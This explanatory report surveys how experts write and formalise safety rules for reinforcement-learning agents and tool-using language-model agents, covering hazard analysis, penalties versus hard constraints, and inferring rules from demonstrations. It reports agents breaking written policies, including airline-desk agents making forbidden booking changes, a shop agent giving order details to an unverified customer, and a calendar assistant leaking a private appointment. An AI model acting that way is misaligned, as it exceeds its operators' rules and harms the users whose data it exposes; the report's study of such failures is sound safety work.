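# How domain experts write safety rules for learning agents, and how the rules fail

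## What is a safety rule for a learning agent, and why write one by hand?

A learning agent is a system that chooses its actions by a method it has learned, rather than by following steps a programmer wrote. A safety rule, or safety constraint, is a condition on the agent's situation or actions that the agent must respect no matter what it would gain by breaking the rule. Examples include minimum distances for cars, dose limits for treatment software, and refund conditions for customer-service agents. Experts in the field where the agent works often supply the content of these rules, and engineers turn it into something a machine can check.

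Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. If the agent is a self-driving taxi, its *state* is what its sensors can detect of its situation, such as its speed, its lane and the positions of other cars. An *action* is what it does next, such as braking or changing lane. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the task is going, here the fare for each completed trip. The *policy* is the learned mapping from states to actions, which training adjusts to increase total reward.

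A language model that works with tools, such as a booking system or a command line, fits the same scheme. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the conversation so far, the tool outputs and the condition of the environment, and an action as a tool plus its arguments. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) models a software-engineering agent this way, with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of the job. "Learning agent" therefore covers both trained controllers and language-model agents here. Because companies also call their rule documents policies, this report uses *written policy* for such a document and "policy" alone for the learned mapping.

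Rules for the two kinds of agent look much alike when written down. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor torque must never exceed a maximum, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses an airline's written policy, which forbids an agent from modifying a basic-economy booking. One rule in *AutoSpec* blocks any destructive file operation unless the target is a temporary file. All of these rules consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the state or action ("is this file temporary?"), joined by "and", "or" and "not".

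### The true boundary and the written one

*Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019), which tests how well untrained people write safety rules, defines the problem in a way that applies to any agent. It assumes a function C(s,a) that is true if and only if action a is safe in state s. The agent does not know C, but people can give it an approximation, Ĉ(s,a). The agent then takes only actions for which Ĉ is true.

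Nobody has C in full, partly because there are too many pairs to judge one by one. The test case of Mandel and colleagues was Riddle Books, an educational game whose software picks hints for children stuck on word problems. Even this small system has about 540 states and roughly 100 hints, or some 54,000 pairs. People write rules instead of lists because one rule settles many pairs. But judging every pair still would not produce C, because there is no authoritative set of answers to check the judgments against. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before deployment whether an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years after the design decisions.

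So Ĉ will differ from C somewhere. An unsafe action that the rule allows (Ĉ true, C false) is *wrongly allowed*, and a safe action that it refuses (Ĉ false, C true) is *wrongly blocked*. Suppose a taxi firm could learn whether each of 1,000 state-action pairs was safe and compare the results with its rule. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly safe (C true) | Truly unsafe (C false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
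| Rule allows (Ĉ true) | 700 | 20 wrongly allowed | 720 |
| Rule blocks (Ĉ false) | 100 wrongly blocked | 180 | 280 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of allowed actions that are safe, here 700 out of 720, or 97.2%. *Recall* is the share of safe actions that the rule allows, here 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Allowing unsafe actions lowers precision, and blocking safe ones lowers recall.

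Mandel and colleagues put precision first, since the agent may take any action that the rule wrongly allows. They also point out that a rule can easily achieve high precision by forbidding almost everything. A rule that allowed 50 of the 800 safe actions and none of the unsafe ones would have a precision of 100% and a recall of about 6%. The makers of Riddle Books tried something close to this. Education experts had written new hints for particular states, and at first the game showed each hint only in the exact state its author wrote it for. The results were poor, probably because the system had too little freedom.

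Some of the sources define positives and negatives the opposite way. Ma and colleagues call behaviour "positive" when the rule flags it as unsafe, so their false positives are safe actions that the rule blocks, and their false negatives are unsafe actions that it allows. Under that convention, the same taxi rule has a precision of 64% (180 of 280 blocked actions were unsafe) and a recall of 90%.

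Both measures have a weakness that matters particularly for learning agents, because they weigh every pair equally. If an agent chose at random from the allowed actions, about one in 36 of its choices would be unsafe. But training steers an agent towards actions that earn a high reward. If one of the 20 wrongly allowed actions does so, a rule with 97% precision on a list of cases could fail far more often on the road.

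### Why not let the agent find out for itself?

Without a handwritten Ĉ, an agent that learns by trial has to cause harm before it can learn which actions are harmful. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm. At the start of training, the arm hasn't learned anything yet, so it may flail about at random and hit someone nearby.

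The usual answer is to train in a simulator, and where a good one exists the objection is much weaker. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced those environments, acknowledges that most training takes place in simulation, where a crash does no harm. But they expected simulation to be inadequate for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, which are hard to simulate faithfully. One can also train a model to predict harm before the agent acts, but if the model wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the agent takes that action in the real world.

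Language-model agents can read, so an operator can simply put the written policy in the model's instructions and rely on it to comply. Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated airline service desk. Of 353 tool calls that would change a booking or other record, 66.3% broke at least one of the clauses that the researchers had encoded. The figure falls to 36.8% if the clause on customer confirmation is read as allowing one confirmation for a batch of changes. The model was fairly small, with 26 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, at 86.9%.

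### Why not put a price on harm?

Designers can also penalize danger in the reward. *FAITH* (2026) gives the usual form, which replaces the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − β·max(h(s), 0), where h(s) measures how far the state is beyond the safe limit and β sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty is subtracted from the task reward, a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh it.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. To use invented numbers, a careful policy might complete 10 trips a day with 0.01 collisions on average, while a reckless one might complete 15 trips with 0.1 collisions.

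| Fare per trip | Fine per collision | Careful, per day | Reckless, per day | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 195 | 250 | reckless driving |
| 20 | 2,000 | 180 | 100 | careful driving |
| 50 | 2,000 | 480 | 550 | reckless driving |
| 20 | 25,000 | −50 | −2,200 | staying parked, for 0 |

At a fare of 20, careful driving is the best strategy only if the fine is between about 1,100 and 20,000. Below that range, the taxi earns more by driving recklessly and accepting the fines for collisions. Above it, the taxi does best by never leaving the garage, a simple case of Ray and colleagues' warning that an agent under too severe a penalty may fail to learn anything. In the third row, the fine is unchanged, but higher fares make reckless driving the best strategy again. A rule against pulling out into a gap of less than two seconds avoids this trade-off between fares and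 collisions because it removes the manoeuvre from the options at any fare.

Experiments show the same trade-off. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated vehicle follow a weaving line that swings 2.5 metres to either side in a lane whose safe limit is 1.8 metres. With a low penalty for leaving the lane, 1.8% of test episodes were safe. With a high penalty, all of them were, but the typical lateral error was 1.11 metres. Their own method, a hard constraint that corrects each action so that a safe way back always remains, was also safe in every episode, with an error of 0.53 metres. When a drone flew a loop under a ceiling, 99.9% of episodes were safe with the high penalty and 47.3% with the low one, but the high penalty again led to about twice the tracking error of the hard constraint. The researchers designed both tests so that the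 task conflicted with safety, which puts a penalty at a disadvantage. Their method also needs a model of how the vehicle moves. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, says the main advantage of the softer methods is that they don't need one.

Sometimes no penalty weight produces the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows this with a small example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is some limit between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. No value of c gives this answer if we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x instead. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For every c above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x.

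Their other argument is about accountability, and I find no good reply to it in the literature on penalties.

Anyone can check a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may be better when a quantity is a preference rather than a requirement, and they acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

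### Hard and soft rules

A *hard* rule must hold at every step, while a *soft* rule may only need to hold on average or with high probability, or may be broken for a penalty. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to state a constraint. One of the most popular is a limit on the expected total cost over an episode, which is the usual form in the field's standard model, the constrained Markov decision process. The strictest forms require the cost to stay under its threshold at each step with probability one.

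The difference is easy to miss because both kinds are called "constraints". A taxi limited to an average of 0.1 collisions per shift can crash in one shift out of ten and stay within its limit. In the lane-keeping test of Yun and colleagues, two standard algorithms that use average limits kept only 30.0% and 64.2% of episodes safe.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard rules where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of a power grid's voltage limits, and soft rules where the system can recover, such as from going slightly too fast. In practice, it advises using both, with soft penalties to shape the agent's behavior during training and a hard filter on the actions it carries out.

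How an expert states a rule and how strictly the agent must keep it are separate choices. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) expresses safety knowledge as logical formulas and gives the agent a reward of 1 if the predicted next state satisfies the formula and 0 if not. Across its simulated robot tasks, the agent satisfied the constraints at a rate of 0.95, compared with 0.16 for a standard algorithm with no constraints. The rule is still soft, because the agent can break it and only lose reward. A written policy in a language model's instructions is also soft, because nothing stops the tool from running a forbidden call. It becomes hard when a gate, a check outside the model, can refuse the call before it runs.

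Hard enforcement of Ĉ is not the same as hard enforcement of C. A taxi that obeys its rule at every step can still take any of the 20 actions the rule wrongly allows.

### What the expert knows and what the engineer knows

Ray and colleagues report the objection that constraints merely move the problem, since a mistake in a constraint makes an agent unsafe just as a mistake in a reward does. They answer that separating the "don'ts" from the "dos" still helps, because a ban on striking people carries over from one task to the next, whatever a robot is building. That seems right, but someone still has to write the "don'ts" correctly.

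Writing a safety rule depends largely on knowledge that a machine-learning engineer lacks. Siddique divides this knowledge into five parts: how the system physically works and fails, what the safety standards require, how such systems have failed in operation, how the setting changes the stakes, and calibrated judgement about risk. The division is a conceptual framework, not a measurement, but his example of the setting is persuasive. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised assembly cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. An engineer who looked only at the motion data could not tell these cases apart. "The expert" is usually several people, since a compliance specialist may know a standard by heart but fail to recognise a new kind of fault. Experts also differ in their analyses.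 Siddique says that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees, so Ĉ depends on which expert is asked.

The engineer knows which variables the agent can observe, which predicates a program can compute from them, and what a training process is likely to exploit. A driving instructor can say "keep your distance from an obstacle, or slow down if you must get close". Barez and colleagues turn such a rule into a formula that requires either that the distance to the object is at least a lower bound, or that the speed is under a limit while the distance stays below an upper bound. The instructor can supply the bounds but probably wouldn't think to ask whether the car can measure that distance reliably.

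The translation is easy to get wrong. In their example of a robot on a slippery grid, Barez and colleagues print the inequality backwards in one place, so the formula requires the robot to stay close to every unsafe cell. The inequality is correct elsewhere in the paper. Written rules mainly fail by leaving something out, forbidding too much, or, as in this example, meaning something other than what their author intended.

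## How do experts work out what is unsafe?

There are three main ways to find out what a rule should forbid. Experts can reason backwards from the harms they want to prevent. They can judge examples of what an agent might do, so that someone can draw rules from their judgments. Or they can carry out the task themselves while a program infers what they are avoiding.

### Working backwards from harm

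The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method for reasoning backwards from harm. With older methods such as fault trees, analysts look mainly for parts that might break. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, because the parts of a complex system can all work as designed and still interact dangerously.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to learning agents and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. The drone carries a package through a forest and senses obstacles with a laser scanner. It must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and come within 0.5 metres of the delivery point.

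The analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. The drone has four: death or injury of a person, property damage, damage to the drone itself, and failure of the mission. They then list *hazards*, the system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. The drone has three:

- It comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation.
- It fails to reach its destination.
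- It fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

A hazard has to be a state of the system itself, so for a drone, a strong wind does not count. It also has to be a state that the designers never want, so flying does not count either. A drone can crash only if it flies, but it has to fly to do its job.

Experts can restate a hazard as a *constraint*, which says what the system must do about it. Senczyszyn and colleagues list two. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The second constraint is sensible because the drone may break the first. Both concern the same hazard, and the paper gives no constraints for the other two hazards. The 0.25-metre figure came from the operating requirements, not from the analysis. STPA helps experts decide what to limit, but someone who knows the equipment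 usually has to supply the number, as facility managers do for cooling plants.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. In a conventional drone, the path planner and the motor controller would be separate boxes. A trained policy has no such parts, because one neural network turns sensor readings into flight commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divided the mission instead, testing the agent separately on takeoff and navigation, on avoiding obstacles, and on descent and landing.

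For each part, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions (or failures to act) that lead to a hazard in a particular context. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the standard form of the statement: who acts, in what way the action is unsafe, the action, the context, and the hazard it leads to. A checklist of four types keeps the search systematic. For obstacle avoidance, it produced these entries:

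| Type | What the drone might do | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing | Does not steer away as it nears an obstacle | Too close to an obstacle |
| Action given when it is unsafe | Swerves when nothing is there | Fails to recover from the manoeuvre |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts to steer away too late | Too close to an obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not swerve hard enough | Too close to an obstacle |

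The last entry doesn't fit its type well because it concerns force rather than duration. The checklist works better for on/off commands than for a controller that can swerve by any amount.

Finally, the analysts identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. Nobody can find these reasons by inspecting a neural network, so Senczyszyn and colleagues changed the drone's surroundings and watched it fly past a tree 20 times in each condition.

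| Condition | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 of 20 |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 11 of 20 |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 8 of 20 |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 of 20 |

The samples are small, so even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The most useful finding is that, with one tree and no wind, the drone completed every flight but still came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres. An ordinary evaluation would have given it a perfect score, but the analysts noticed the problem because they had written down a constraint to check.

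They judge the agent safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is harder to accept, because the agent broke their main constraint in still air. To correct this, they retrained the drone with wind and a penalty for flying too close, which makes the separation rule a soft constraint. They do not report whether it then did better.

Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method cannot guarantee analysts will find every loss scenario, and that their tests may miss rare cases. The tests can link crashes to wind but cannot show why the network chose a particular action. The division into subtasks depends on expert judgement. A real forest may also cause failures that the simulator cannot reproduce.

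STPA also works for agents that use tools. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply it to an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. They ask what each affected person values and treat the opposite as a loss. For a user who values privacy, a leak of private information is a loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it emails the user's colleagues.

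Their first requirement bars private information from such emails unless the user permits it. A program cannot check this reliably, since it would have to judge what is private. They therefore refine the rule to treat every detail of an event as private from anyone who is not attending, which a program can check against the guest list. The refined rule is easier to check reliably, but it also holds back harmless details until the user approves them.

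### Handing part of the analysis to a language model

STPA takes a lot of time and needs experienced people, so few software teams outside fields like aviation use it. Language models can quickly produce long lists of possible hazards, and researchers have been testing them as assistants since at least 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had ChatGPT suggest possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. They concluded that such models may be useful to human analysts.

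In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. Given 20 groups of people whom the app might affect, the model listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards within minutes, for less than two dollars. They then used it to merge the hazards into 50, while a person supervised how broad each one should be.

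Some of the results were valuable, such as the hazard of the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have thought of. Others were weaker. One listed "hazard" is the lack of a central dashboard, which is more a missing tool than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues conclude that developers still have to judge which items are relevant and important.

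*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports human ratings of a language model's suggestions for an example from the STPA handbook. Of 50 unsafe control actions, 39 were correct and useful, six were correct but useless, and five were wrong. Of 50 loss scenarios, 49 were correct and useful. The model may have seen the handbook in training, so an unfamiliar system would be a harder test. The ratings also don't measure how many unsafe actions the model left out, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

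*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to prevent omissions. It creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This yielded between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system across models from five vendors. Omissions are still possible because the model writes the initial list of losses, hazards and controllers. If it leaves out a controller, the software creates no slots for that controller.

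The same tool runs eight automatic checks on the draft. They look for problems such as vague wording and unverified safety standards, the latter because language models sometimes cite standards that do not exist. The tool will not export a finished report until the draft passes or an engineer overrides the checks with a written reason. Such checks can catch a vague constraint like "the system should be safe", but not a precise distance that is wrong.

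An engineer still makes the final judgment in all of these systems. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 cases from the car industry. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers describe each hazard and then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The models described plausible hazards but rated them much less reliably, often ignoring details of the driving scenario or misjudging whether a driver could keep control. This suggests that reviewers should shift time from polishing descriptions to checking the ratings, which determine how strict the safety requirements will be.

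### Drawing rules from judgements about cases

Some harms depend so much on circumstances that experts struggle to state a general rule. A lawyer may not be able to define when a chatbot should give legal advice, but can usually say whether its answer to a specific question is acceptable. A University of Washington project built a method on such judgments, modeled on how courts develop law through individual decisions.

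In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five possible styles of response: a warning about prohibited content, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with legal facts, and a follow-up question. The experts then discussed which facts about a case determined which styles were appropriate.

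In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. The experts asked where the company operates, whether any users are minors, what kind of data it collects, what is in its terms of service, and whether its advertisers also collect data. A rule can use each of these as a predicate, such as "some users are minors".

Next, a language model rewrites the case to vary one fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they collect it and share it with the company. Members of the public then rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be. The experts decide which facts matter, and the public helps decide which answers are acceptable. The paper describes this process but does not measure how an agent guided by the finished cases would behave. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*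 (2026), a legal analysis of the approach, says the main benefit is that detailed examples can, at least in theory, give an AI more specific guidance than broad principles.

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) turned judgements into explicit rules for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health. About 600 members of the US public helped to set the objectives (outcomes to seek or avoid), and seven mental-health experts worked out which behaviour would achieve them. GPT-4 wrote some of the rules by generalising from example responses and the experts' explanations of why each was good or bad. The experts wrote others themselves, after rating responses to get into the right frame of mind. The result was 9 to 27 rules for each of three levels of risk.

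The experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. The weights ran from 0.13 to 0.65, so the experts were far from unanimous about many of the rules. To score a response, a language model grades how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the program takes the weighted average:

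score = Σ (grade × weight) / Σ weight

On 65 test responses, the scores correlated with the experts' verdicts at r = 0.84. A response the experts judged good scored higher than one they judged bad about 96% of the time. That is impressive for so few rules, though 65 responses is a small sample.

However, the average has the same weakness as a penalty in the reward, because high scores elsewhere can outweigh a serious violation. Suppose a response follows a rule with weight 0.6 and completely breaks one with weight 0.2. Its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5, which is positive even if the broken rule required giving a suicidal user a crisis line.

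Cases also help experts come up with rules. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts drafted rules for OpenAI's models. Discussion became richer once the experts had example conversations to look at, and mistakes that recurred in those conversations became obvious candidates for rules. But the experts had no model that followed their draft, so they could not find out whether a rule worked or had side effects.

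The researchers then built a tool that lets experts edit a rule and immediately see how a model's answers change. In sessions with 22 experts in mental health and law, 51.9% of the statements written with the tool contained something not found in published rules for AI models. With a simpler editor that also allowed testing but lacked built-in scenarios, the figure was 18.2%. One group proposed that a model should refer users to a lawyer whenever they want to share confidential information. Although more of the tool's statements were new, other experts rated the two sets of rules about equally. The tool's AI also suggested some of the wording. Participants rarely challenged each other, so a group's agreement may partly reflect politeness.

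The deeper problem with this route is that experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses using the same instructions. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed because each consistently applied a different clinical philosophy, not because they were careless. An average of their ratings would therefore describe a position that none of them holds.

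Agreement was much higher, at about 0.77, when clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) judged how chatbots handled suicide risk. Their task was probably easier because they were looking at one kind of danger and sorting responses into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Experts may therefore agree on narrow safety questions even where they disagree about good care in general.

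*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports that developers who wrote their own criteria without experts found them generic, but also thought that relying on experts for everything would be too slow and expensive.

### Inferring rules from what experts do

Experts sometimes cannot say what they know. An experienced driver, for example, keeps a safe distance without being able to give a formula for it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is meant to recover such unspoken rules from recordings of experts at work.

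In ordinary constrained learning, someone supplies the constraint and the agent looks for the best policy that satisfies it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

Here r is the reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and c is above zero when an action is unsafe. In the inverse problem, the program has the reward and the demonstrations, and it must find a c that would make the experts' behaviour the best choice available.

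However, many constraints can fit the same behavior. Suppose a taxi driver takes passengers from a station to a hospital. The trip takes 5 minutes past a school, 7 minutes by the main road, or 9 minutes through an industrial estate, and she always uses the main road. If only speed mattered, she would drive past the school, so something apparently rules that street out. But we can't tell whether the estate is also ruled out, because she would avoid that slower route anyway. Her choices fit equally well with a ban on the school street alone, a ban on both the school street and the estate, or a ban on every street she has never used.

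A common answer is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. That would allow the taxi to drive through the estate, and if the road there is dangerous, the taxi would still take it the first time the main road was closed. Banning everything unfamiliar would be too strict, because the taxi would then have no way to reach the hospital.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a program that estimates how closely each state resembles those the experts visited and keeps the estimated value of unfamiliar states low, instead of choosing a constraint. They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, then compared their agent with one trained without constraints and with VICRL, an earlier method that infers constraints explicitly. Each cell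 gives the average reward and then the cost, which measures safety violations.

| Task | Human | No constraint | VICRL | Papadopoulos and Vouros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

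The new method reduced violations by between 30% and 92% compared with training without constraints, but the humans did every task without a violation, and no trained agent matched them. On the last two tasks, both safety methods produced agents with negative rewards, so these agents were safe partly because they failed to do the job. VICRL had more violations than the unconstrained agent on the first task. The new method also doesn't produce rules that an expert could read and correct.

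Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do recover a constraint, by the same reasoning as in the school street case. Their program learns how the robot moves, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions to find ones that would have earned more reward. If the expert took the best permitted path, any path that earns more must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

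They tested this in four mazes with hidden obstacles. To measure accuracy, they divided the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas by the total area the two covered. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the inferred constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps.

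The weak point is the assumption that experts do as well as the rules allow. In a simpler experiment, the program only had to locate a boundary at −3.0. It estimated −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fitted the assumption less well. People's demonstrations will often fit it badly. If the taxi driver avoids the school street because she dislikes speed bumps, the program will treat avoiding that street as a safety rule.

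An expert could spot that mistake if the result were readable. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (Müller, Böcking and Färber, 2022) used decision trees to produce if-then rules, such as when to brake. To keep the list short, it dropped rules that covered too few of the recorded states. With a threshold of 0.5% and 15,000 recorded steps, a situation that took up fewer than 75 steps produced no rule. A shorter list is easier to check, but an emergency may well take up fewer than 75 steps. The "experts" were trained agents, not people, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method captures human skill.

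### What each route tends to miss

Nobody seems to have used all three routes on the same system and compared the resulting rules, so we can only compare the routes by how they work. The delivery drone is a convenient example.

STPA produced the rule about keeping away from obstacles without anyone having to see a crash. Of the three methods, it is the best for anticipating accidents that have never happened. But its results depend on the list of losses and the control structure, so it misses hazards nobody listed. It also provided no basis for setting the distance at 0.25 metres rather than 0.5.

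Drone pilots could help set that number by watching recordings of flights. They might accept a gap of 0.25 metres in still air and reject it in a strong wind. But their judgments would cover only the recorded situations and might conflict. Judging one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In the calendar example, reading an appointment and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but doing one after the other causes the leak.

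Recordings of the pilots' flights would show what distances they keep, including habits they could not explain. The recordings would not reveal the danger of power lines if no profitable route went near any. They might also make a pilot's personal caution look like a requirement. Demonstrations are therefore most useful for setting the details of a rule whose purpose is already clear, and are a poor way to discover dangers that good experts never go near.

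## In what forms can a rule be written?

Once experts have decided what an agent must not do, someone has to write it in a form a machine can check. The form affects what the rule can express, which numbers the expert must supply, and whether the expert can read the result.

The delivery drone example illustrates the differences. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not say how quickly the drone must react when it comes too close to an obstacle, so an expert might add a time limit. The drone would then have to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles (the separation rule) and, if it came closer, restore that distance within two seconds (the recovery rule).

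| Form | What the expert supplies | Can it express "within two seconds"? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Thresholds | Only if the state includes a timer | Anyone who knows the variables |
| Temporal logic | Thresholds and time windows | Yes | People trained in the notation |
| Cost with a budget | What counts as a violation, and how much is acceptable | Only with a timer, and usually only on average | Mainly machine-learning engineers |
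| Trigger, check and enforce | An event, a test and a response | Only inside the code for a test | Anyone, except for that code |
| English sentence | The sentence | Yes, but someone must interpret it | Anyone |

### Predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not"

The separation rule needs only one predicate, distance ≥ 0.25, where "distance" is the gap to the nearest obstacle. The recovery rule is harder, because the drone's current position does not show how long it has been too close. An engineer can add a timer that runs while the drone is too close and resets when it is clear:

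distance ≥ 0.25 or seconds_too_close ≤ 2

Joining the two rules with "and" would leave the two-second limit with no effect, because any state that satisfies the separation rule also satisfies the recovery rule. The recovery rule matters only after the drone has broken the separation rule. The expert therefore has to keep the two rules apart and decide how strict each should be. For example, the drone might have to keep its distance 99% of the time but recover within two seconds every time.

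Rules for language-model agents often take this form too. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula for this rule has two predicates joined by "or". The first tests whether the payment method matches the one on the order, and the second tests whether its name contains "gift_card". Neither tests whether the gift card already exists, so that part of the written policy depends on some other check. A formula like this is easy to read, but its meaning depends on what each predicate computes.

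This form also cannot express the order of events unless the state includes a history. The same shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Looking up an order is a normal action, so a check of that call alone finds nothing wrong. In one test case, an agent with a safety monitor gave order details to a customer whose identity it had not confirmed.

### Temporal logic

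Temporal logic adds operators for time. One version, signal temporal logic, suits quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains, its formulas need only predicates, "not" (¬), "and", and a timed "until". The other operators follow from these:

- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some time between a and b seconds from now, and φ holds until then.
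- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") means that φ is true at some time between a and b. It is short for "true U[a,b] φ".
- G[a,b] φ ("always") means that φ is true at every time between a and b. It is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, or "φ never fails".

Some authors write ◇ for F and □ for G. Without an interval, the operators cover the whole flight. The drone's rules become:

Separation: G (distance ≥ 0.25)

Recovery: G (distance < 0.25 → F[0,2] (distance ≥ 0.25))

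The arrow means "if … then", so the recovery formula requires that whenever the drone is too close, it is far enough away at some moment in the next two seconds. The agent needs to keep track of time, even though the formula contains no timer. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) trains agents on a similar rule, which gives them 30 steps to return to a central region after they visit a target. To obey it, an agent has to know both where it is and how long ago it visited the target.

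The notation is precise, so the expert gets exactly what the formula requires. A drone satisfies the recovery formula if it backs off to 0.25 metres for an instant and then moves in again. If the drone should stay clear for at least a second, the last part of the formula has to be F[0,2] G[0,1] (distance ≥ 0.25). "Until" can also surprise people. The formula "motors_off U[0,60] pad_clear" requires the motors to stay off until the launch pad is clear, but it also requires the pad to clear within 60 seconds. If the pad never clears, the drone breaks the rule even if it never starts its motors.

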